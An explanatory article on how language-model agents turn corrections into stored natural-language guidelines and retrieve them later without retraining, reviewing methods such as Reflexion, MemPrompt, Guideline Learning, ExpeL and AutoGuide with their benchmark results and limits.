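# How LLM agents learn reusable guidelines from corrected errors without weight updates

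## What does it mean to learn from corrections without changing the model?

An AI agent that runs on a large language model can improve at a job without any retraining or other change to the model. When an output turns out to be wrong, the agent or a second model writes a short rule about the mistake, and a program adds that rule to the text the agent's model reads the next time a similar input comes in.

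Medical coding is one job where this could help. After a hospital stay, a coder reads the discharge summary and assigns standard billing codes to the diagnoses and procedures in it. Some of these are status and history codes, which record background facts such as long-term use of a drug or a cancer treated years ago. They are easy to miss because the facts they record are seldom the reason the patient came in. *LearnActCoder* (Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the things a coding agent may repeatedly miss. Suppose an auditor points out on Monday that the agent left out the code for long-term use of a blood thinner. The agent fixes that note, but on Tuesday it leaves out the same code for another patient whose medication list includes the same drug.

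### Why the error comes back

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation, one word or part of a word at a time. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the continuation. The weights normally stay fixed after release. A model with fixed weights is called frozen, and its user can change only the prompt. An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, carries out the actions specified in the model's output (searching a database, running code, filing a form) and feeds the results back into the prompt.

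On Monday the auditor's remark was part of the prompt. Then the conversation ended, and the remark went with it. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write the agent's choice of action as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $I$ for the standing instructions, $o_t$ for what the agent observes at step $t$, and $m_t$ for whatever the agent has just retrieved from an external memory. If $\theta$ is fixed and $m_t$ is empty, an agent corrected on Monday is unchanged on Tuesday unless someone edits $I$ by hand, which people do in practice. Without such an edit, the correction can affect later behavior only through $m_t$.

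Retraining would change $\theta$ instead. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) gives the usual reasons organisations avoid it: the cost of training infrastructure, the risk that new training damages existing abilities, and the need to repeat evaluation and safety checks for every update.

A sentence in the prompt can have some of the same effect as a weight update because of in-context learning, the ability of a frozen model to perform a task from instructions and a few examples in its prompt. The system still has to find the right sentence for each new input, and most systems use embeddings to do this. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Similarity search compares the new input's embedding with those of the stored items and returns the closest ones. The common measure is cosine similarity,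 $\cos(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which equals 1 when the two embedding vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

### The loop

In the coding example, the full cycle runs like this:

1. Act. The agent codes a note and leaves out the blood-thinner code.
2. Receive a correction. A correction is a signal that an output was wrong, together with the right answer or an account of the fault. Here the auditor supplies the missing code.
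3. Write. A language model turns the correction into a guideline, a short natural-language rule meant for reuse: if the medication list shows a long-term blood thinner, check for the long-term-use code. Some systems keep the case instead, meaning the record of this particular note and its outcome.
4. Store. The guideline goes into a guideline store, which may be a database or just a text file.
5. Retrieve. When Tuesday's note arrives, a program searches the store and puts the matching guidelines into the prompt.
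6. Act again, this time with the guideline in view.
7. Discard. Guidelines that mislead the agent, or that no longer hold, leave the store.

Systems differ in when each step happens. The banking agent that Tablan and colleagues studied writes to its store only after a conversation has ended and the feedback is in, so that a mistake it makes confidently partway through cannot be stored. GitHub (2026) lets its Copilot coding agents write entries while they work, and adds the most recent entries for a code repository to the prompt when a new session starts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begins every session with an empty context and then loads its notes, including some it wrote from the user's corrections. Anthropic also advises users to add an instruction by hand when the agent makes the same mistake a second time.

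The last step is the easiest for builders to leave out. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe a guideline pipeline that IBM ships in its products, and concede that it cannot detect stale or harmful guidelines.

### Retrying a task and carrying a lesson to another

Much of the early evidence for learning from written feedback comes from agents that retried the same task. The best-known example is *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which tested an agent on household chores in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. After a failed attempt, a language model reads the record of the attempt and writes a paragraph on what went wrong. The environment resets, and the agent starts over with that paragraph in its prompt. The agent keeps at most three such paragraphs.

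In one task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found the mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stood, but then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. In its reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. It succeeded on the second attempt. Over 12 rounds of attempts and reflections, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks, while the same agent without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

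The note about desk 1 is useless in any other room. A more general note, such as "check that the object is within reach before trying to use it", could help elsewhere, but nothing in Reflexion's set-up rewards the model for writing one.

In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) also had models answer the same questions twice. Nine models took a 1,000-question multiple-choice exam, saw the correct answers to the questions they got wrong, and wrote reflections on their mistakes. They then answered those questions again, using the reflections with the answers removed. Every kind of reflection raised the score. But the models re-answered only the questions they had got wrong, so the score could not go down, and even an agent that was told only that its first answer was wrong improved significantly. The experiment does not show whether any of these reflections would help on a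 new question. Renze and Guven leave storing reflections and retrieving them for similar problems to future work.

The banking study by Tablan and colleagues falls between the two situations. An agent attempted 97 customer-service tasks four times each, and every task had its first trial before any had its second. When the later tasks first came up, the agent's memory therefore already held lessons from most of the others. Those lessons seem to have helped very little. On first trials, the agent solved 9 tasks with a memory built from full corrections and 6 with no memory, a difference well within chance. By the fourth trial, the agent with memory solved 23. Nearly all the improvement came from repeating the same task, although a newly simulated customer made each conversation slightly different. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule.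 That is plausible, but it means the study provides evidence about recurring situations and little about new ones.

A cleaner test uses different tasks for learning and testing. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent collect lessons from feedback on 60 programming tasks, then froze the stored lessons and tested the agent on 49 new tasks. They scored the first version it delivered for each task, before the simulated user gave any feedback on it. The score rose from 36.4 to 38.2 with one model and from 37.0 to 38.6 with another. If these gains hold up, the lessons do transfer to new tasks, but the gains are much smaller than those from retrying.

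### Where corrections come from

The most informative correction is a labelled answer, a record of what the output should have been that the system can compare with its own. Ghaffari and colleagues built their memory this way from 25 discharge summaries with known billing codes, with mixed results on later notes. However, a model that sorted the 1,028 mismatches attributed about a quarter to gaps in the documentation, mostly codes in the billing record that the discharge summary alone did not seem to support. This group included some status and history codes. No professional coder checked the sorting, but if it is roughly right, guidelines cannot fix part of the error in the opening example, and a rule learned from those labels would push the agent to guess.

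A user's remark is easier to give but vaguer. "Clean temporary files before finishing" could be a standing preference, a rule for one project, or a one-time instruction, and the system has to decide which before it stores anything. The user doesn't need to know the right answer, only to notice that the model has misunderstood the question.

Environments often give only a pass-or-fail signal, such as whether a test passed. That signal doesn't identify which of thirty steps caused a failure, so the model has to work that out itself. Averaged over all four trials in experiments by Tablan and colleagues, an agent solved 6.4% of tasks without memory, 10.3% when it learned from the pass-or-fail signal, and 17.0% when it also received the verified sequence of actions after each failure. Of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved, the agent solved 5 with the signal alone and 22 with full corrections.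 With the signal alone, the agent could record only what to avoid after a failure, because it had no way to know what would have worked. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, but the comparison between the two kinds of feedback does not obviously favour their product.

Finally, the model can judge its own work, but the results then depend on how accurate its judgements are. For programming tasks, Shinn and colleagues had GPT-4 write its own tests and reflect when a program failed them. On one set of Python problems, only 1.4% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised accuracy from 80% to 91%. On another set, 16.3% were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. When they removed the tests and had the model reflect without them on 50 hard Rust problems, it solved 52%, compared with 60% for a single attempt without reflection.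 The model couldn't tell which of its programs were already correct, and it broke some of them by editing them. Later models program far better than GPT-4 did in 2023, but they still depend on accurate judgement, because an agent won't record a mistake if it wrongly believes it has succeeded.

Most studies take corrections from benchmark labels or simulated users, and few involve people correcting an agent during real work. A language model played the banking customers, and the feedback on each task was perfectly reliable. TellOnce's main experiments also use simulated users. Zhou and colleagues extracted 142 real corrections from two months of one person's coding sessions, but used them only in a smaller diagnostic test. IBM's pipeline is in commercial use, but Jayaram and colleagues tested it on a benchmark because production logs rarely include an authoritative record of whether a task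 succeeded.

The best evidence from real users comes from GitHub. In a randomised comparison, developers merged 90% of the code changes that Copilot's coding agent proposed with memory switched on, and 83% with it off. That is a large effect for a deployed product, if GitHub's own figures are reliable. But Copilot's memory mainly holds facts that the agents discover about a repository, such as that a version number must match in three different files, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well an agent learns from being told it was wrong.

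### From GPT-3 to agent memory

In the early 1980s, Roger Schank and others worked on the idea that a failure should call up the memory of an earlier, similar failure. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) revived this idea for GPT-3. When asked what word is similar to "good", GPT-3 answered "wood" because it interpreted the question as being about sound. The model output its interpretation of the question along with each answer, so a user could see the mistake and reply that "similar to" refers to meaning. The system stored this reply with the question as its key, then attached it to later questions that were similar enough.

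The design assumes, as every later system does in some form, that a fixed model makes similar errors on similar inputs, so feedback on one input will also work for similar ones. This assumption held very well on questions about word relations. GPT-3 interpreted 37% of the questions correctly without memory, 80% when the prompt included as much recent feedback as would fit, and 98% when the system looked up the relevant feedback. The users were simulated, and the questions covered only a handful of relations in varied phrasings, which suits the method.

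Moral judgements were harder because the same feedback can apply to situations that share almost no words. For example, the remark that this is about lying to authority applies both to filling in a false time sheet and to telling one's parents that one is studying while at a party. Ordinary similarity search tended to miss such pairs, so Madaan and colleagues used another model to rewrite each situation as a guess at the feedback it would need, and searched with that guess. Accuracy on these questions was 34.4% without memory, 38.5% with ordinary search and 45.2% with the rewriting step.

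MemPrompt stored what the user said. In 2023, several groups had the model write the rule itself. In *Guideline Learning for In-Context Information Extraction*, Pang, Cao and colleagues (2023) generated rules from wrong answers and their labels, and again rewrote inputs before searching. ExpeL, also from 2023, drew reusable lessons from a practice phase.

By 2025 and 2026, research had moved to agents that take many steps and keep their memory across weeks of use. Luo and colleagues sort these systems by what they store. Some store the full record of each attempt, others store a critique of a single attempt, and the most abstract store rules drawn from a batch of similar attempts, which take up far less text than the attempts. Many systems mix the three.

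Researchers have also been changing how they judge memory. Older benchmarks mostly tested whether an agent could recall a fact from an earlier conversation. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues for a stricter test, which runs the same agent on the same tasks with its accumulated memory and with that memory wiped, to see whether the memory makes it act better.

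## How does generalise-then-retrieve work?

Guideline Learning, a method Pang and colleagues published in 2023, is a clear example of generalise-then-retrieve. They built it for information extraction, which turns ordinary text into structured records. One such task is to name the relation between two words in a sentence. In "The shipments have arrived into the stock", the shipments could be the contents of a container or things that have reached a destination. The benchmark's annotators had a written rule that verbs of motion take priority, so the second answer is correct, but a model that has never seen the rule can only guess.

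Pang and colleagues' method recovers the kind of rules found in an annotators' manual from the model's mistakes on a small labelled set, and puts a few of them in each prompt. The manual itself would not fit, because the instructions for one well-known set of relation labels run to over 33 pages and the version of GPT-3.5 they used could take in only 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time.

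### The learning loop

The method depends on the generaliser, a language model whose prompt specifies what to leave out. Pang and colleagues tested the method on two tasks and wrote a separate generaliser prompt for each.

The first task concerns Chinese stock-market announcements. A program finds every phrase such as "168,700 shares", and a model writes a sentence explaining what the number refers to. The system then has to decide whether the number belongs to a certain kind of event, such as a shareholder selling part of a stake. For this task, the generaliser is instructed to keep everything about the trading behaviour and drop company names, people's names and dates. From a sentence about the 48,574,700 shares that Mr. Wang Yun held before a sale, it should produce "The shares held before the reduction."

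For the second task, naming relations, the generaliser makes two calls. One cuts the sentence down to the words that express the relation, and the other finds a category for each of the two related words, such as Person or Product. So in both tasks, a person had already decided which kinds of detail matter.

During learning, the system goes through the labelled inputs several times, five for events and three for relations. For each input $x$ with correct label $y$, it does the following:

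1. Generalise. The generaliser rewrites $x$ in its general form, $\tilde{x}$.
2. Retrieve. The program compares the embedding of $\tilde{x}$ with the embedding of every guideline in the store. It keeps at most three guidelines, and only those whose cosine similarity passes a threshold: 0.95 for events and 0.92 for relations.
3. Answer. The model reads the task instructions, a few fixed worked examples, the original input and the retrieved guidelines. It returns its reasoning, an answer and the number of the guideline it relied on, or −1 if it used none.
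4. Write. If the answer is wrong, the program makes a new guideline and puts it on a waiting list.
5. Update. At the end of the pass, the waiting guidelines enter the store. The program also deletes guidelines with a poor discard score, which it computes from the answers that relied on them.

Because of the waiting list, the guidelines stay the same throughout each pass, and the first pass runs with an empty store. After learning, a new input goes through only the first three steps. The model answers each question eight times for events and five times for relations, and the program takes the most common answer, so the method takes a fair amount of compute.

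Pang and colleagues call the fourth step "reflect". In their general description, a language model looks at the input, the wrong answer and the right answer, and writes a rule. The version they tested is much simpler. The program just joins the general form to the correct label:

$$r = \tilde{x} \oplus y$$

If the general form is "The shares held before the reduction" and the label is "no event", the guideline is that shares held before the reduction do not trigger an event. This guideline is a labelled example with the names removed, and it doesn't draw on the wrong answer or explain the mistake.

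The general form is therefore the search key and also becomes the guideline's applicability condition, which specifies when the guideline holds. If the generaliser keeps a useless detail or drops an important one, the error affects both the guideline's content and which inputs retrieve it.

### The share-sale example

Pang and colleagues explain the generaliser's purpose with an example in which the task is to decide whether a sentence reports an "equity underweight", their term for a shareholder cutting its stake. The store contains two corrected cases when a new input arrives.

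| | Sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| New input | Xinguang Investment actively reduced its shareholdings of this company by 300,000 shares | unknown |
| Case 1 | Xinguang Investment passively reduced its shareholding in the company by 300,000 shares | not an event |
| Case 2 | Jinying Technology actively reduced its shareholdings of this company by 200,000 shares today | event |

Case 2 is the useful one because both sales are active, but Case 1 looks more like the input because it has the same firm and number of shares.

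Counting shared words illustrates the problem, though Guideline Learning compares embeddings, so the real similarities would be different. Here, the similarity of two sentences is the number of content words they share divided by the number of distinct content words in the pair. Words like "its" and "by" are left out, and singular and plural forms count as the same word. The input and case 1 share seven of nine words, differing only in "actively" and "passively". The input and case 2 share five of twelve, so a search using this measure would rank case 1, the wrong case, first.

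The generaliser turns the input into "One company actively reduced its shareholdings of another company". Case 2 gets the same general form, while case 1 gets "passively" in place of "actively", so case 2 now correctly ranks above case 1.

| Text used for the search | Overlap with case 1 (passive) | Overlap with case 2 (active) |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 7/9 = 0.78 | 5/12 = 0.42 |
| General forms | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
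| General forms without "actively" or "passively" | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/3 = 1.00 |

In the last row, the generaliser has also removed "actively" and "passively" as incidental. Both cases now match the input perfectly. Worse, the store holds two guidelines with the same condition and opposite labels, and both can end up in the prompt. If the generaliser drops "actively" from the input but leaves the stored guidelines alone, the overlap is 3/4 with each, so they still tie. A better search can't fix this, because the search key no longer contains the word that separated the two cases. The answering model still receives the original input, so it might detect that the sale was active, but in the last row's version neither guideline would indicate that this matters.

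It isn't obvious to a person which words to protect, either. In one worked example from Pang and colleagues' prompts, a Mr. Peng defaults and a securities company disposes of the shares he had pledged. The announcement describes this as a passive reduction, but the prompt's correct answer counts it as an event, which conflicts with the label on case 1. The example is probably invented, so the conflict doesn't weaken the argument, but a generaliser told to keep whatever is relevant will have to make many choices like this one.

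*MemCo* (2026), a system in which agents share records of what worked in their environments, generalises more carefully. If a specific object has a clear role in the task, MemCo replaces the object with that role, so a kettle can become "the thing to heat". Otherwise it keeps the object as a condition that a new situation has to match before an agent can use the record. Some records therefore probably apply to fewer situations than they could. For the share sale, a guideline that is too narrow would be better than one that is too broad, because a broad one can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, while a narrow one just fails to help.

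### Choosing which inputs to label

Guideline Learning needs labelled inputs, and a label produces a guideline only if the model gets that input wrong. Pang and colleagues therefore tried to pick inputs on which a mistake was likely. They had the model answer each unlabelled input several times, at a setting that makes its answers vary, and measured how much the answers disagreed. If $p(c \mid x)$ is the fraction of answers that chose class $c$, the entropy is

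$$H(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

If the model answers a yes-or-no question eight times and all eight answers agree, the entropy is 0. A split of seven to one gives 0.38, and an even split gives 0.69, the maximum for two classes. Pang and colleagues labelled the 50 highest-entropy announcements out of 400 for each type of event, and the 500 highest-entropy sentences out of 1,000 for relations.

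Selecting inputs by entropy finds those where the model's answers vary, which are not always the ones where a guideline would help most. If a model wrongly classifies the sentence about the shipments as a container relation every time, its entropy on that sentence is 0, so the sentence isn't selected. Random sampling would have a chance of finding the mistake.

### Results with GPT-3.5

Pang and colleagues ran their experiments on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. Current models would have different baseline scores and might need different or fewer guidelines.

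For relations, the test used 1,000 sentences from a benchmark with nine relation types. It measured F1, which combines precision (the share of reported relations that are correct) with recall (the share of correct relations that the model finds). F1 was 63.0 with an empty guideline store. Guidelines from 500 sentences raised it to 65.8 when the sentences were chosen at random, and to 66.9 when the entropy method chose them. The best supervised model, whose weights were trained on the benchmark's labelled data, had reached 91.3, so the guidelines closed about a seventh of the gap between the empty store and that model.

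The F1 scores for the four types of stock-market event were:

| Event | Empty store | Random examples | Selected examples | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder reduces stake | 61.5 | 63.4 | 63.8 | 68.6 |
| Company buys back shares | 87.1 | 87.9 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| Shareholder increases stake | 67.7 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 71.4 |
| Shares frozen | 52.5 | 53.9 | 56.2 | 63.2 |

Guidelines from selected examples added between 0.9 and 3.7 points. They beat guidelines from random examples by only 0.1 to 2.3 points. Pang and colleagues give no margins of error, and differences of this size could easily be noise on test sets of 165 to 200 announcements. Still, selected examples did better than random ones on all four event types and on relations.

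The supervised model scored higher on three of the four event types, but the dataset's labels were generated automatically and contain many errors. Pang and colleagues relabelled the test announcements about reduced stakes by hand. On the corrected labels, the supervised model scored 64.4, while GPT-3.5 scored 75.3 without guidelines and 77.4 with selected guidelines. The guidelines therefore accounted for about two points of GPT-3.5's 13-point lead.

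The supervised model also needed far more data, having trained on more than 25,000 labelled announcements, compared with 200 for Guideline Learning. When Pang and colleagues trained it on 192, its scores were very low on all four event types and recovered only with thousands more. A prompted model was therefore the better choice in 2023 for someone with a few dozen labels per class.

It is less clear whether guidelines were the best use of those labels. The version with an empty store used the same few worked examples every time and none of the other labelled inputs. A fairer comparison would have used the same labels in another way, for example by retrieving the most similar labelled sentences as worked examples.

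Pang and colleagues drew random samples of 50 guidelines and judged over 90% of them precise and unambiguous. When the dataset's automatic labels replaced human ones, the figure fell by 17.2 points, and deleting low-scoring guidelines recovered only 3.3 points. The drop makes sense because the program copies the label into the guideline, so a wrong label produces a wrong guideline.

One harmful guideline came from such an error. Under this guideline, selling outstanding shares through the centralised bidding system does not trigger a stake-reduction event, although another guideline correctly treats sales through the trading system as events. Other harmful guidelines came from poor generalising. The generaliser produced "X (Food) Y (Food)" from a sentence about homemade tomato soup, and the resulting guideline classed any such pair as a thing and its origin. The relation depended on the words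 "tomato" and "soup", which the generaliser had removed. Another guideline took the fragment "early in the Y (Product)" as a sign that one word is a message and the other its topic.

Pang and colleagues also found that many of the accurate guidelines were still too narrow, because each came from a single error. They suggest a generaliser that summarises several similar errors at once.

### Does the generalising step help?

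Pang and colleagues call the generaliser critical, but they don't report a run without it. Emptying the guideline store shows how much the guidelines add, but not whether general guidelines work better than the original sentences with their labels.

A proper test would have to separate the generaliser's two roles, for example by searching with general forms but showing the model the original cases. It would also need new thresholds, because two sentences full of different names and dates may never reach a similarity of 0.95, however relevant they are.

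Other studies have tested parts of the idea, mostly on systems that retrieve worked examples. An, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Based Few-Shot Selection for In-Context Learning*, worked on translating questions into database queries. Before searching for similar examples, they had a model rewrite each question as a description of the operations it required. "Show all majors", for instance, became a description of selecting distinct values in a column. On Spider, a benchmark that tests models on databases absent from the examples, GPT-4 answered 76.1% of questions correctly with random examples, 76.7% with examples retrieved by the original wording, and 81.3% when the same embedding model retrieved examples by the rewritten wording.

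Searching by the original wording therefore barely helped. With an older code model, it lowered accuracy from 72.2% with random examples to 67.6%, while rewriting raised it to 74.5%. The benefit of rewriting varied widely, however. On BIRD, a harder benchmark, it added at most 0.6 points for any of four older models with this embedding model, and between 1.8 and 3.1 points with another.

More recent models also show a small effect on BIRD. In *Are These Modules Worth Their Cost?*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared searching by the full question with searching by a version that masks database-specific names. Masking was better with all four models, by 0.6 points with GPT-4o-mini and 1.1 points with GPT-5.4. That is 9 to 17 more correct answers out of 1,534, and total cost rose by 12% to 29%. They tested each method's gain only against using no examples, not against the other method,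 so the agreement across models is better evidence than any single result.

Masking is a milder form of generalising, because a placeholder can preserve the type of detail it replaces. In *CBR-to-SQL* (2026), which answers questions about healthcare databases, a model replaces each diagnosis or procedure with the names of the table and column that store it. The search key then contains little medical vocabulary, so a general-purpose embedding model can handle it.

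The later system most similar to Guideline Learning is *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which is for agents that use software tools. A model writes rules from failed attempts, then translates each rule into fixed fields, such as its topic and the type of tool involved, with a limited vocabulary for each field. The system translates each new query the same way before searching for rules. With a small Llama model, accuracy on two benchmarks was 26.5% and 50.1% without rules, 29.4% and 54.1% when the search used ordinary wording, and 31.1% and 56.6% when it used the fields.

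So more than half of the improvement came without the abstract search key. The rest is uncertain, because 1.7 points on the first benchmark's 70 test queries is about one query. The search by fields also first removes rules for tools the agent doesn't have, which may account for some of the difference.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Rule Retrieval and Reasoning with Self-Induction and Relevance ReEstimate*, tested the search step more directly. They used existing libraries of rules instead of rules learned from errors. Before each search, a model looked at the question and guessed what general rule might apply, and the program searched with the guess. The results with GPT-4o and an embedding search, in per cent, were:

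| | Family relations | Synthetic everyday rules | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule ranked first, original question | 2.1 | 30.4 | 9.0 |
| Correct rule ranked first, guessed rule | 12.3 | 65.2 | 56.0 |
| Correct answers, no rules | 42.7 | 92.3 | 76.5 |
| Correct answers, search with original question | 34.1 | 88.1 | 80.7 |
| Correct answers, search with guessed rule | 52.2 | 86.4 | 80.8 |
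| Correct answers, guessed rule shown and no search | 50.8 | 87.8 | 83.0 |
| Correct answers, correct rule supplied | 93.5 | 89.4 | 98.7 |

Generalising the question made the right rule much easier to find in all three libraries. This is strong evidence for the search half of generalise-then-retrieve, at least when the stored rules are abstract and the questions are concrete. The gains were less consistent with keyword search. On the everyday rules, it ranked the correct rule first 68.9% of the time with the original question, 58.4% with the guess alone, and 75.8% with both. Some of the words that generalising removes evidently help with matching.

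Better retrieval did not reliably lead to better answers. Accuracy rose by 18 points on family relations, barely changed on criminal law, and fell slightly on the everyday rules, where GPT-4o did best with no rules at all. When the model was given its own guessed rule instead of retrieved rules, it did almost as well on family relations and better on the other two sets. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having the model state the problem in general terms. In Guideline Learning, the answering model never receives the general form, and Pang and colleagues did not test whether providing it would have worked as well as the guidelines.

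## How is a correction turned into a guideline?

Guideline Learning avoids the hardest part of writing a guideline, which is working out why the answer was wrong. Its program pairs the general form of an input with the correct label. Most other methods have a language model explain the mistake and then write a rule. The model usually has a long record of the agent's actions and a single judgment of the result, so it has to guess which action caused the failure and in what other situations that action would be a mistake.

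### One verdict, many actions

Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop. A customer returns a broken lamp that cost $80, having paid $50 by credit card and $30 with a gift card. The agent does the following:

1. It opens the order summary, which lists the total and the credit card but leaves out the gift card.
2. It confirms that the lamp is still within the return period.
3. It refunds $80 to the credit card.
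4. It emails the customer.

An auditor marks the refund as wrong because $30 should have gone back to the gift card. The mistake may have been in step 1, when the agent relied on the summary, or in step 3, when it paid out without checking further. If the auditor had given only a pass or fail, the mistake could also have involved the email or the return period. The lesson could apply to gift cards, any order with two payment methods, or refunds in general.

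Failure attribution is the search for the step that caused an agent to fail. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) defines this as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the wrong outcome. In *DeFA* (2026), a model looks for it with a counterfactual test, judging whether a correct action was possible at a given step and whether the agent would have succeeded by taking it and carrying on from there. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent uses the table to compare two rankings at step 16, and the final count appears at step 19. The model picks step 16, as the human annotators did.

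More than one step can pass the test. Opening the full payment record either at step 1 or just before step 3 would have prevented the lamp refund failure. When several steps qualify, DeFA's model chooses the one that explains the failure most directly, which is a judgement call.

Current models are not very good at finding the step where a run went wrong. Zheng and colleagues gave five commercial models the transcripts of failed runs and asked for the failing step. On runs that averaged nine steps, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 were right 43% to 52% of the time. On runs that averaged 29 steps, they were right 25% to 39% of the time. That is much better than picking a step at random, but a model with this accuracy would often write its guideline about the wrong step. The percentages for the long runs are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, so the ranking of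 the models means little. Some answers marked wrong may be defensible, because human labels for the failing step are often ambiguous. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that choosing the step can take substantial knowledge of the subject.

Part of the difficulty may be getting the model to state an answer that it already encodes internally. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the failing step in 48% of short runs, while the model itself identified it in at most 14% when prompted. However, the classifiers were trained on labelled examples, which the prompted models lacked.

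### Writing from one error at a time

*Failures Pave the Way* (2023) introduced TRAN, which writes rules while working through a stream of questions. The model explains each wrong answer and turns the explanation into one or more rules of the form "if …, then …". It then answers the same question again with each rule in its prompt, and TRAN keeps only the rules that fix the answer. If no rule works, TRAN sets the question aside and tries to write a joint rule from that question and similar unsolved ones.

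With a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, TRAN raised accuracy from 75.4% to 91.6% on questions that test for social stereotypes. Asking the model to reason step by step, with no rules, gave 85.3%. These questions come from templates, so one rule about not assuming that a person is rich or poor can cover many of them. On three text-classification tasks, the gains were 0.4 to 2.0 points.

In *Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models*, Wang and Li (2023) use a separate model to write the guideline. For their system, SALAM, they trained a small assistant model on feedback written by GPT-4. The assistant compares the wrong answer with the correct one, explains the likely reason for the error, and writes a guideline. They prompt it not to mention the correct answer, which stops it from presenting that answer as advice.

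SALAM raised the accuracy of Flan-T5, an open model with 11 billion parameters, from 42.4% to 48.6% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. When Wang and Li showed the model similar past mistakes without guidelines, accuracy fell to 37.9%, so the improvement seems to have come from the guidelines. On a small sample of the same tasks, GPT-4 improved from 72.9% to 75%.

Both systems answer short questions, while *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier et al., 2026) covers agents that take many steps and get one attempt at each task. After each attempt, a model reads the task, the full record of the run and a pass-or-fail verdict. It writes a short analysis, then a guideline that states when it applies and what to do.

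They tested this on Gaia2, a benchmark that simulates a phone with 12 apps. The agent learned from tasks in eight simulated worlds and was then tested in two others with the same apps but different contacts, files and calendars. With GPT-5-mini, its success rate rose from 48.3% to 56.1%. This is good evidence of transfer to new tasks, though the test had only 76 tasks, each run three times. On a customer-service benchmark, the rate rose only from 36.7% to 38.0%, and it fell slightly in one of three domains.

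On Gaia2, guidelines from failed runs helped more than guidelines from successful ones (58.9% versus 49.9% when the agent used only one kind). The whole advantage came from tasks that involved searching for information. Allard and colleagues also tried letting the agent use its early guidelines while it was still collecting new ones. The agent did better during practice but scored only 50.7% on the test tasks. They suspect that an agent with guidance makes fewer and narrower mistakes, so its later guidelines don't cover the basic errors that come up in new tasks.

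### Comparing a failure with a success

If the agent has also succeeded at the same task, a model can compare the failed run with the successful one. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) let an agent retry each practice task until it succeeded or ran out of attempts. A model then compared a failed run with a successful one and updated a shared list of rules by adding rules, rewording them, or voting them up or down. It also looked for good practices across successful runs on different tasks. The model was told to write general rules that did not mention the runs themselves, and the agent received the whole list on every new task.

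*AutoGuide* (Fu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of pair to locate the mistake. A program finds the first step at which the two runs differ. A model then describes the situation at that point and writes advice for it. The description becomes the guideline's condition. In one pair, the runs differed at the first action, on the main page of a copy of Reddit. The resulting guideline was that an agent on this page looking for a specific forum should click the "Forums" link just above "Wiki".

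Fu and colleagues compared the two kinds of guideline with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, and Allard and colleagues later repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Tasks | No guidelines | ExpeL | AutoGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 54.5 | 59.0 | 79.1 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 30 | 35 | 46 |
| Reddit (WebArena) | 8.0 | 21.8 | 47.1 |
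| Phone apps (Gaia2, with GPT-5-mini) | 48.3 | 50.9 | 50.8 |

AutoGuide's large lead in 2024 disappeared on the newer benchmark. It helped agents search, but on tasks that required a series of actions, they did worse with it than with no guidelines. The later comparison probably favors Allard and colleagues' own method, because they gave it 244 practice tasks and ExpeL only 76, and used a larger model to choose its guidelines than to choose AutoGuide's. Even so, both ExpeL and AutoGuide, the older methods, seem to add little to a recent model.

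The condition attached to each AutoGuide guideline appears to matter. On the shopping tasks, guidelines raised the success rate from 30% to 37% without conditions and to 46% with them. Oddly, a description of the current situation with no guideline raised it to 36%, almost as much as guidelines without conditions.

The first difference between two runs may have nothing to do with the failure. For example, two shopping runs might start with different search terms and both find the right product, but only one then chooses the wrong size. The method also needs tasks the agent can repeat, and an agent that has refunded the wrong card, for example, can't simply start again.

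### Grouping similar errors

A model that sees several related errors at once can look for what they have in common. *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (2024) has a model write principles from single mistakes and then condense them into about five points, which go into every prompt. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieved In-Context Principles from Previous Mistakes*, add a second, more specific kind of advice. Their method, RICP, works as follows:

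1. A weaker student model answers a set of training questions.
2. For each mistake, a stronger teacher model reads the student's reasoning and the correct answer. It writes a broad reason, such as "overlooking details", and several specific insights.
3. A program groups the mistakes whose reasons have similar embeddings.
4. The teacher reads samples from each group and writes task-level principles, which go into every prompt.
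5. When a new question arrives, the program finds the most similar mistakes in each group, drops insights that repeat each other, and adds a few of the rest as question-level principles.

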